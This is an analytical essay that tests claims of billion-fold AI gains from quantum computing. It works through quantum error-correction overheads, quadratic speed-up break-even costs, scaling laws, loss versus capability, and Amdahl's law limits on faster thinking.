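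Google showed in 2024 that this works on its Willow chip. Each time the team widened the grid, from 3 to 5 to 7, the logical error rate fell by slightly more than half, ending at about 0.14% per round. If that pattern holds, reaching one error in a million rounds would take a grid 27 wide, or about 1,450 physical qubits, and reaching one in a trillion would take nearly 8,000. Better physical qubits would reduce both qubit counts.

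Researchers have also reduced the number of physical qubits needed. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. By 2025 Gidney had lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, although the calculation would take up to a week. Newer error-correcting codes that link distant qubits need about 90% fewer physical qubits, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026).

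### Ten thousand multiplications a second

Error correction also makes operations slow. The bottleneck is usually the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1 and which programmers can use to build ordinary logic. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) estimate that each gate takes 170 microseconds, or about 165 rounds of error correction at a microsecond each. A 3 GHz processor completes a step in a third of a nanosecond, about 500,000 times faster. All six researchers worked at Google's quantum laboratory, so they had no incentive to make quantum computers look slow.

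Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, assumed a much better machine that might exist in the coming decades. It has 10,000 logical qubits, takes 10 microseconds per operation and can connect any qubit to any other. Its speed at 16-bit multiplication works out as follows:

1. Multiplying the digits of two such numbers takes 200 operations in sequence, or 2 milliseconds.
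2. Each multiplying circuit, with the equipment that supplies it, occupies about 474 logical qubits, so 21 circuits fit on the machine.
3. Twenty-one multiplications every 2 milliseconds make 10,500 a second.

Nvidia's A100 chip, from 2020, performs 195 trillion operations a second. The quantum computer therefore starts out nearly 20 billion times slower than a single chip, a gap larger than the billion-fold lead it is supposed to provide. Its speed is about a hundred-billionth of a brain-equivalent.

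Some of these assumptions have improved. *The Fast for the Curious* (2025) allows one Toffoli gate every d rounds, which for a grid 30 wide means one every 30 microseconds instead of every 170. But *Enabling Chemically Accurate Quantum Phase Estimation in the Early Fault-Tolerant Regime* (2026) still assumes that a round takes one microsecond. Machines that use trapped ions as qubits have lower error rates, but their rounds take 1 to 5 milliseconds, thousands of times longer.

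### Loading the data

Hoefler and colleagues' machine can take in at most one bit per qubit every 10 microseconds, which is a billion bits a second across its 10,000 qubits. The A100 takes in data 10,000 times as fast.

Ordinary chips read every weight of a language model for each token they generate. The 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B take up 1.1 trillion bits, which an H100 can read in 42 milliseconds. The quantum computer would need 19 minutes, so if it also had to read every weight for each token, it would take about four hours to generate a ten-word sentence.

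Many proposals avoid this by assuming quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would hold the data and let a program look up many entries in combination. Nobody has built a QRAM at a useful scale. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) that the ordinary processors needed to keep a QRAM free of errors could often solve the original problem themselves.

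Getting answers out of a quantum computer is hard too, because each run gives only one string of bits. Reading a trillion trained weights from a quantum state would take at least a trillion runs. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers suit "big compute" problems on small data. Training a language model takes a lot of computing, but it also uses some of the largest datasets anyone has assembled.

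### When a quadratic speed-up pays for itself

Most of the quantum speed-ups proposed for searching, optimising and machine learning are quadratic, like Grover's, meaning that a quantum computer makes M checks where an ordinary computer makes M². Babbush and colleagues calculated how big a job must be for the quantum computer to finish first, given that each of its steps is slower.

Let t_Q be the time for one quantum check, t_C the time for one ordinary check, and S the number of ordinary processors sharing the work. The two machines finish together when

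M × t_Q = M² × t_C / S

which gives M = S × t_Q / t_C, and a running time of S × t_Q² / t_C.

The paper uses a very simple check of only 100 Toffoli gates, which takes the quantum computer 17 milliseconds. It generously allows the ordinary processor one step per gate, or 33 nanoseconds for the whole check. Against one processor, M, the ratio of these times, is about 515,000. The quantum computer breaks even at 270 billion candidates, after running for 2.4 hours, and any smaller search finishes sooner on the ordinary processor.

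| Ordinary processors | Candidates at break-even | Running time, 170-microsecond gates | Running time, 30-microsecond gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 × 10^11 | 2.4 hours | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 100 days | 3 days |
| 1 million | 2.7 × 10^23 | 280 years | 9 years |

The candidate counts are for the slower gates. The last column applies the 2025 assumption to the same formula. The running time is proportional to the square of the gate time, which puts trapped ions at a disadvantage because their gates are slower. If every step took a thousand times longer, the 2.4 hours would become 280 years.

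Real checks are also more complicated. For one optimisation problem with 512 variables, Babbush and colleagues calculated a break-even time of 320 days against a single processor and 880 years against a thousand processors. Hoefler and colleagues compared their future quantum computer with one special-purpose chip and set a two-week limit for breaking even. Within that limit, a check could contain at most a fifth of one 16-bit multiplication, while running a neural network once takes billions of multiplications.

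The formula also shows that, even against a single processor, a quadratic speed-up makes a job a billion times faster in actual time only if the job takes the quantum computer about 280,000 years, or 9,000 with the faster gates. Calculating a speed-up by just taking the square root of a large number of steps leaves out t_Q and t_C, the time each step takes on the quantum and classical computers.

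With a larger speed-up, the quantum computer overtakes ordinary ones much sooner. If the ordinary computer needs M⁴ checks, the quantum computer in the simple example overtakes even a million processors after 2.3 minutes. Babbush and colleagues could name only a few algorithms with such large speed-ups, and none of them trains neural networks.

### Quantum machine learning

Exponential speed-ups would outweigh all these overheads, and researchers have proposed several for machine learning. The best known comes from a quantum algorithm for solving large systems of equations, which Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd found in 2009. Its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns. But it needs the equations in quantum form and gives the solution as a quantum state, so loading the equations and reading out the solution can take long enough to cancel the speed-up.

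Some of the promised gains have also shrunk because classical algorithms improved. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum method for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any classical one. It assumed a data structure that let it pick entries at random, favouring larger ones. Two years later Ewin Tang showed that an ordinary computer given the same structure could do nearly as well. Researchers then "dequantized" several other quantum algorithms by finding similar classical ones, though smaller quantum speed-ups often remain.

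Another approach is to build a neural network out of adjustable quantum operations and train it the usual way, by finding which way to nudge each setting to reduce the error. In many such circuits, the error hardly changes whichever way you nudge, a problem known as a barren plateau. Suppose the change in error halves with every added qubit. Adding 30 qubits then makes it about a billion times smaller, and because measurement results are random, detecting it takes around 10^18 measurements. At a million measurements a second, it would take about 30,000 years to work out which way to nudge one setting. *Bridging Classical and Quantum Computing for Next-Generation Language Models* (2025) puts the practical limit for purely quantum models at 6 to 10 layers, and keeps its own circuits to about four.

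**Google's result saves memory.** Zhao and colleagues, from Google, Caltech, MIT and the company Oratomic, have the strongest positive result so far. Their method needs no QRAM. Each piece of data turns part of the quantum state by a tiny angle as it arrives, and is then discarded. In the earlier example of the closed boxes, one query flipped the signs at once. With this method, each sighting of a box that holds a 1 turns its amplitude slightly, and enough of these turns add up to a flip.

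They proved that a small quantum computer can classify data this way with exponentially less memory than any classical machine would need to do the same job from the same stream. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard. In simulations with film reviews and data on gene activity in single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits matched classical methods that stored ten thousand to a million times as many numbers.

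That is still at most 60 million numbers, which fit into about 240 megabytes, less memory than a phone has. The advantage would matter for much larger datasets. The quantum computer is also no faster than a classical computer with enough memory, because both have to go through all the data. Zhao and colleagues say the classical one may be faster in practice. The proven speedups apply only when the classical computer is short of memory. The tasks are also simple, such as drawing a dividing line between good and bad reviews, while a language model does something far more complicated.

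**Training a neural network.** Spiropulu and Neven describe a quantum algorithm that trains certain neural networks in about n + t × log n steps, where n is the number of training examples and t is the number of passes through them. They put ordinary training at t × n² steps. With a trillion examples and one pass, the quantum algorithm takes about a trillion times fewer steps, which in theory beats the billion-fold claim. They add that the algorithm requires QRAM and that nobody knows how to build a QRAM that is both fast and error-corrected. Dividing the trillion by Hoefler and colleagues' gap of 20 billion per operation leaves the quantum computer about 50 times faster than one chip, but companies train large models on tens of thousands of chips.

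A more detailed test appeared in November 2026. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, costed a similar proposal, published in 2024, that turns 100 steps of training into one enormous set of equations for a quantum computer to solve. They added one cost at a time, assuming that only 100 weights change:

| What the estimate includes | Model size at which the quantum method wins | Time the job takes there |
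|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations only | 1,000 weights | 10^9 seconds (32 years) |
| Also loading the start and reading the result | 1 million weights | 10^19 seconds |
| The whole process, against ordinary training | more than 10^20 weights | more than 10^19 seconds |

The model in the last row is 100 million times larger than one with a trillion weights, and training it would take over 20 times the age of the universe. If a tenth of the weights change, the quantum method is never faster.

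Wolf and colleagues based their estimate on an older equation solver, so a better one would help. But they also assumed quantum gates of 10 nanoseconds, thousands of times faster than Babbush and colleagues', and an ordinary processor a million times slower than an H100. Comparing against one H100 instead would make the break-even model about a million times larger again.

Their formulas also limit the possible speedup. To set up the equations, an ordinary computer still has to calculate once how the error depends on every weight. Normal training does this once per step, so for 100 steps of training, the whole process could be at most 100 times faster, even if the quantum computer took no time.

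**Language models with quantum parts.** A few teams have put quantum circuits inside language models, but none of this work makes a large language model train or answer faster than it does on ordinary chips. Kong, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Quantum Transformer for Language Generation*, replaced about 10% of the weights in a 150-million-weight model with circuits on 10 qubits and got text of similar quality. An ordinary computer can simulate 10 qubits with 1,024 amplitudes, so this shows that the parts can work together but not that the quantum part adds anything. *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (2026) ran such circuits on a real quantum processor with an already trained model, with the aim of saving memory.

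### What the makers plan to build

Companies count physical qubits, logical qubits and operations, and a machine can have many of one but few of another. The most useful measure of what a machine can do is the number of operations a program can run before errors ruin it. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) forecasts the first practical uses at a million to a billion operations, and broad use in chemistry, code-breaking and optimisation at a billion to a trillion.

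| Year | Machine | Qubits | Operations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Quantinuum Helios | up to 48 logical | one round of error correction at 48 | built |
| 2027 | Two linked IBM Nighthawk r3 chips | over 1,000 physical | 10,000 | planned |
| 2029 | IBM Starling | about 200 logical | 100 million | planned |
| 2029 | Quantinuum Apollo | hundreds of logical | not comparable | planned |
| 2033 | IBM Blue Jay | about 2,000 logical | 1 billion | planned |

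Google's roadmap has six milestones, ending with a million physical qubits, but doesn't give a year for each one. By 2025 the company had reached the first two. IonQ, which uses trapped ions, had the boldest plan that year, aiming for at least 40,000 logical qubits by 2030.

IBM has partly kept to its plan. It announced the Nighthawk r3 in November and still intends to pass 1,000 qubits in 2027 (IBM, 2026). It will now do so by linking two large chips instead of nine small ones (Holwerda, 2026, *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027*). That keeps the total but postpones the harder problem of joining many chips. In October, IBM researchers moved quantum information between chips with 99% accuracy (Nield, 2026, *Success! IBM Hits 99% Accuracy Transferring Quantum Information Between Chips*). The 1% error rate is still about ten times that of a good operation within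 a chip.

Logical qubits have advanced faster than many people expected. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports a calculation on 70 of them that would take ordinary supercomputers years. But logical qubits also differ in how often they fail. Those on Helios fail about once in 10,000 to 100,000 rounds, while factoring a 2,048-bit number would require around 1,400 that almost never fail.

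EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* gives Starling 20,000 times the computing power of today's quantum systems. This figure probably compares the 100 million operations Starling could run in one program with the 5,000 today's quantum systems can run. The 100 million figure is more useful for judging what Starling could do for AI. If each multiplication takes 200 of these operations, Starling could do half a million multiplications in one program. A language model needs at least 100 billion operations to write one token.

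IBM plans to multiply its number of logical qubits by ten in the four years after 2029. If it kept up that rate until 2049, Gawdat's date, its machine would have 20 million logical qubits. At Hoefler and colleagues' speed, that machine would do 21 million multiplications a second. A single A100 would still be about nine million times faster.

### Where quantum computers could help AI

Quantum computers are more likely to help AI by supplying data that ordinary computers can't calculate. Spiropulu and Neven compare them to a programmable laboratory that produces training data. Chemists already train AI models on calculated properties of molecules, and a model can't be more accurate than the calculations it learns from. These calculations are least accurate for molecules whose electrons strongly affect one another, where a quantum computer should do best. Proteins are another example. Biologists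 took fifty years to assemble the database that AI learned from to predict protein shapes successfully, and it has gaps where proteins are attached to membranes or to other molecules.

Quantum computers could simulate quantum systems much faster than classical computers can, even after counting the overheads. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) estimates that simulating a chain of 100 interacting quantum particles would take two hours on 370,000 physical qubits, against about 100 years by classical methods. That is more than 400,000 times faster, with error correction included. Training an AI on such results would improve its answers about chemistry, but wouldn't make it run faster. Better simulations might also lead to new chip materials, including superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Any gain in computing speed would come from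 the new chips, and only after someone had learned to manufacture them.

Claims that quantum computers will cut AI's energy use also need checking, because comparing the power of one quantum computer with that of a data centre leaves out how much work each does. Spiropulu and Neven put the energy for training a large language model at about 10 gigawatt-hours and think quantum hardware may one day reduce this, because qubits in combination can store data compactly. That again depends on loading the data. If Hoefler and colleagues' machine drew only 25 kilowatts, which is very low for millions of physical qubits, and did 10,500 multiplications a second, each would take 2.4 joules, over three trillion times as much as on an H100. A quantum computer saves energy only where its algorithm cuts the number of steps by a larger factor than that, as it could in factoring or in simulating some molecules.

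For now, AI is helping quantum computing more than quantum computing is helping AI. Google DeepMind and Google's quantum laboratory built AlphaQubit, which uses the same kind of network as a language model to work out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. They trained it first on simulated errors, which they could generate in any quantity, and then on data from a real chip. It made fewer mistakes than the best methods people had designed. Google's engineers also use AI to tune processors and inspect wafers, and are teaching it how a chip's design affects performance.

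AI might also find new quantum algorithms, perhaps even one that trains neural networks without loading much data. Nobody can rule that out for the 2040s. But AI also searches for better classical algorithms, and it found one for 3-SAT in October, so it could reduce a quantum computer's advantage as easily as increase it.

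## Working out what extra speed buys in ability

If someone built a machine that thought a billion times faster than a person, you couldn't tell from its speed alone how much more intelligent it was. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and much better, so it can solve problems that a person might not solve in any amount of time.

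Bostrom imagined a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, which would seem like more than an hour to such a mind. At a billion times human speed, it would seem like nearly 13 years. The faster mind would have more time to think, but its thoughts would still be ones a person could have had. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar point in 1993, when he doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

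A machine can often use extra speed to get better answers. A chess program that examines more positions before it moves plays better chess. To judge a billion-fold claim about intelligence, you need to know how much a given increase in speed improves the answers.

### Why "smarter" has no unit

An exchange rate needs a unit on both sides, and intelligence doesn't have one, since IQ is only a ranking.

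Chess comes closer with the Elo system, which gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win. Only the difference between ratings matters, not their ratio. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave the predictions the same, but a player rated 3,000 would go from having twice the rating of a player rated 1,500 to having 1.6 times as much.

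"A billion times better at chess" could mean winning odds of a billion to one, which is nine factors of ten at 400 points each, or a rating lead of 3,600 points. It can't sensibly mean a billion times the rating. The odds definition works only because chess players agree on what counts as winning. For intelligence in general, one person might count the problems a machine solves in a day and another might measure the difficulty of the hardest problem it can solve, and the two results could differ by any factor.

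### What ten times the computing has bought

Although nobody can measure intelligence in general, researchers can measure how much better machines get at particular tasks. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected decades of records from five fields and compared results with the computing power behind them. In each field, exponential growth in computing bought roughly linear gains:

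result = a + b × log₁₀(computing)

Here a is the starting level and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. A billionfold increase is nine tenfold increases, so it adds nine times b if the line continues that far.

| Field | Gain from 10 times the computing | Gain from a billion times |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 2,180 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 2,210 Elo points |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error falls by 0.33 °F | error falls by 3 °F |
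| Predicting protein shapes | 6.7 points out of 100 | 60 points |
| BP's offshore exploration wells | success rate up 43 percentage points | up 387 points |

These trends can't all continue as far as the last column extends them. A success rate can't rise by 387 percentage points, so the trend for oil wells has to flatten long before computing increases a billionfold. The average error of three-day forecasts was 3.0 °F in 2017, so a fall of 3 °F would make them almost perfect. That won't happen either, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow into large ones within days.

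Chess leaves more room for improvement. A gain of 2,180 points gives a program odds of about 280,000 to one against its old version, which is still several thousand times short of a billion to one. Odds of a billion to one would require a gain of 3,600 points, which at this rate would take nearly 10^15 times the computing.

The slow gains are easiest to explain with chess. Suppose a player always has ten possible moves. Looking four moves ahead means examining 10^4 positions, and each further move multiplies that number by ten. A program that examines every position can therefore look only nine moves further if it runs a billion times faster. Weather models have a similar problem. Making the grid twice as fine takes about eight times the computing, so a billion-fold increase allows ten doublings, which would shrink the 9-kilometre grid that Europe's forecasting centre used in 2016 to about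 9 metres.

Some of these figures are weaker than others. Thompson and colleagues found usable computing data for only five protein programs, and dropped three of the four oil companies because their data were too sparse or looked unreliable. Programs also improved in other ways while computers got faster, and the effect of computing estimated from a fitted line can include some of that progress. Computing explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings but only 49% in Go.

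Better methods can replace a great deal of speed. Deep Blue was a supercomputer, but a study that Thompson and colleagues cite found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz home computer from 1994. Projecting ability from hardware alone may therefore greatly underestimate it, even when the hardware figure is right.

### A billion times the computing, 2.8 times less error

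Language models have their own measure, called loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 5% gives a loss of about 3, 37% gives about 1 and certainty gives zero, so lower is better.

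Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that loss fell smoothly as computing increased:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is the computing used in training and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing divides the loss by 10^0.05, or 1.12. A million times divides it by 2, and a billion times divides it by 2.8. With a billion times the computing, a model that had a loss of 3 and typically gave the right token a 5% chance would have a loss of 1.06 and give it 35%. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed later studies and found exponents near 0.05 in nearly all those that fitted the same simple formula.

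Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to use a billion-fold increase in computing. By their exponents, the model should become about 3.7 million times larger and process about 145 times as much text at each step, but take fewer than twice as many steps. Later researchers found it better to use more of the increase to process text. The steps must run in order, but the work inside each one can run in parallel, so nearly all of the increase is in throughput. A billion-fold gain in serial speed would let the old model finish its training sooner but wouldn't by itself make it any better.

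The formula can't hold forever. Nobody can know for certain whether the next word is "chocolate" or "cheese", so some loss will always remain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual way to include this floor:

L = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

More computing reduces only the second part of the loss, not the floor, L∞. Suppose the loss is 2.7 and the floor is 1.7. If a billion times more computing divides the remaining 1.0 by 2.8, the total falls to about 2.06, a drop of less than a quarter. Formulas with a floor usually have a larger α, so this example slightly understates the drop. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formula to fail by about 10^24 operations of training, give or take a factor of ten. Companies have since trained models with far more operations than that, and loss is still falling.

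### Small gains in loss and large gains in ability

A billionfold increase in computing divides the loss by only 2.8, but loss is hard to translate into ability, and much smaller falls have come with big changes in what models can do.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal record of loss, which the post calls log-perplexity. The measurements use OpenAI's own program code, which OpenAI kept out of the models' training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The probabilities here follow from them:

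| Loss | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | the first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects |

Between GPT-4, which made frequent mistakes in school algebra, and a model that produced new mathematics, the loss fell by only a sixth.

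One reason is that errors compound. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The model finishes the task correctly about once in 23,000 attempts. If its error rate falls by a factor of 2.8, it succeeds about once in 35 attempts, some 660 times as often. With the same improvement, the longest task it completes half the time becomes only 2.8 times as long, growing from 69 steps to 195. Tasks just beyond the old model's reach give the largest ratios, so when a writer says a model has become hundreds of times better, it helps to check whether they chose such a task.

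Another reason is that the average treats all tokens alike. Most are easy to predict, such as the end of a long word or a closing bracket. Suppose one token in a hundred holds the step that solves the problem, and a better model raises its probability from 1% to 50%. The model now finds the step half the time instead of almost never, but the average loss has fallen by only 0.04. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth progress in loss might hide such sudden changes. They compared it with economic growth, whose steady curve doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

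Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same objection to relying on loss alone in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

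### The break in the trend in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss unexpectedly began to fall faster in February 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the 13 published values. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until that month and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take less than six months at the new pace, compared with more than three years at the old one.

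The 2020 formula implies the opposite, because each further drop takes more computing than the last. A drop of 0.156 from GPT-4's level would take about 43 times as much computing, whereas the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Either OpenAI's methods improved a great deal or the old exponent fits OpenAI's code badly.

Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably set off an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but that doesn't mean it caused this bend. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and gained two years of ordinary research progress at once. This fits the rest of the record, in which loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*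 (2026) concludes from that flat stretch that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up and won't last.

The measurement may also be at fault. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Ability has also not obviously kept pace with the fall in loss. METR's researchers have tried to explain why loss broke its trend while two broad indexes of ability didn't, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They tentatively suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. So loss falling seven times faster does not mean that AI is getting smarter seven times faster.

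### Waiting for the world

Even a much better mind has to wait for some things, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait. A chemist waits for a reaction to finish, an engineer waits for parts to arrive, and a drug company waits to see whether patients recover.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, gave the argument its standard form in 1967. He was writing about computers with many processors, but the arithmetic works for any project that speeds up only in part. If w is the share of the original time that can't get faster, and everything else becomes s times faster, then

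overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

A 100-day project might consist of 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting. If the thinking goes ten times faster, it takes 9 days and the project takes 19, which is about 5.3 times faster overall. Even if the thinking took no time at all, the project would still take 10 days, so faster thinking can never make it more than ten times faster.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking a billion times faster |
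|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

In the first two rows, nearly all the benefit comes from the first thousandfold speedup, and the remaining factor of a million adds almost nothing. A ten-year project could finish a billion times faster only if its waiting time totaled no more than a third of a second.

Amdahl's law can also lead people to underestimate the gain from extra speed, because it treats the time spent waiting as fixed. A clever machine could plan experiments well enough to need fewer of them, or run a hundred at once. Sometimes it can replace them with calculation, as biologists now do for many protein shapes they once had to measure in a laboratory. People also tend to take on bigger projects when they have faster tools, and waiting may take up a smaller share of those projects. So the formula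 gives the maximum speedup for a project done the way people do it now.

A forecast is mistaken if it assumes that progress speeds up by the same factor as thinking. The usual sign of this mistake is that the forecast doesn't mention what the project has to wait for.

### What happened to software, AI research and mathematics

By 2026 AI had sped up some kinds of work enough to test this.

Software is the clearest case. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. In terms of Amdahl's law, one part of the job went 2.8 times faster and the whole went 1.3 times faster. That would happen if coding were 36% of the work of a release and the rest, such as deciding what to build, testing and reviewing, took as long as before. Instant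 coding would then raise releases by at most 56%. This is a rough calculation, since 180% is the top of a range and more activity isn't quite the same as more speed.

The companies' evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research conflicts. Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure is a share of changes, not of time, so it can't be used as w in the formula, but it does suggest that people remain a bottleneck. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

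METR's estimate for Anthropic is higher. METR put the company's progress at about twice the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They point out that this is a far bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, if half of research time goes on waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips, the other half has to go 5.7 times as fast to make the whole 1.7 times as fast.

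The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help caused the speedup. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast that year, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents weren't good enough then to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling in late 2025. If both doublings came from the same new kind of training, Anthropic adopted it later, and the share due to AI is much smaller than 80%. This alternative is reasonable, and a few more quarters of data should help to decide between the two explanations.

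Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It also reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks AI still lacks know-how in each field, working pipelines and experiments. Experiments, at least, take time in the physical world.

Mathematics needs hardly any laboratory experiments, and a computer can check a proof written in Lean. By Amdahl's law, faster and better thinking should therefore make the most difference here, and it has. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. The first version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, 2026,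 *AI #196*).

A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read the first version. Checking by computer removed the wait for a human reader.

Nobody has worked out how much of this success came from speed, how much from many parallel attempts and how much from better ideas. Speed alone seems an unlikely explanation, because mathematicians had 167 years to find a proof. Alpöge also guided the approach for part of the way. The result shows that AI can now do things in mathematics that no person had managed, but not what it could do in medicine, where w is large.

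### Bengio's wall of difficulty

Bengio dismissed Gawdat's forecast as unscientific in 2022, arguing that research on a problem can stall for decades or leap ahead after a single breakthrough. He added that people should be warier of such a prediction the more exact it looks.

La Presse also quoted Gawdat as saying that the next century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the current rate, a figure Kurzweil used in 2001. That is an average of 200 times today's pace. By Amdahl's law, this could happen only if no more than 0.5% of the time progress now takes is spent on steps that can't be sped up, or if AI finds ways to avoid waiting for them.

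Bengio's other objection was that intelligence may have limits. Many problems run into what he called "an exponential wall of difficulty", where each small addition to the problem multiplies the work. If every added item doubles the number of steps, a computer that can just manage 100 items will manage 130 once it is a billion times faster. With a better method, whose steps grow by 30% per item, the same speedup would raise the limit from 100 items to 179. The faster machine would be a great help with such problems, but it would not be a billion times more capable.

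Some of these arguments have held up better than others. The first still holds, because nobody has produced a basis for the figure of a billion. The large advances of 2026 don't supply one, since there is still no unit of intelligence to measure them in. The pace of progress also remains difficult to forecast, even for careful forecasters. Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast less than three months after their previous one. Even the most aggressive version of the earlier forecast had given a probability of under 4% to progress as fast as METR's estimate implies.

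New 3-SAT algorithms found by AI show that the work needed to solve very large problems grows more slowly with size than most experts thought possible, but the algorithms don't help at any practical size. P versus NP, the question of whether such problems can be solved quickly, is still open.

The argument also has a gap, whatever the answer to that question. Exponential difficulty limits anyone who wants the exact solution to every case, but people don't get exact solutions either. Chess and Go become exponentially harder the further ahead you look, yet programs beat every human player by using good approximations. Finding proofs is in general at least as hard as 3-SAT, yet the Riemann hypothesis was still settled. Exponential difficulty is a good reason to doubt that intelligence can grow a billion-fold, but a poor reason to expect it to stop near the human level.

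In the same reply, Bengio wrote that we can be confident that AI smarter than people is possible, and doubted only that it could be "wildly more intelligent". In mathematics at least, his first claim has proved right sooner than most people expected.

### How little speed would be enough

Someone who accepts all this may still reply that a billionfold speedup never mattered. Bostrom described another possibility, collective superintelligence, in which many ordinary minds together far outperform any existing group. Today's hardware can already run tens of millions of copies of a good open model. If a future model could do a researcher's job without being smarter than a good scientist, and a company ran a million copies at only ten times human speed, they would do ten million researcher-years of work every year. That is more than the nine million or so full-time researchers UNESCO counted worldwide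 in 2018 would do.

The copies would still have to wait for experiments, and many would duplicate one another's work. The hard part of the assumption is whether a model can do the whole job. But the reply shows that drastic change could still happen even if a particular figure is wrong.

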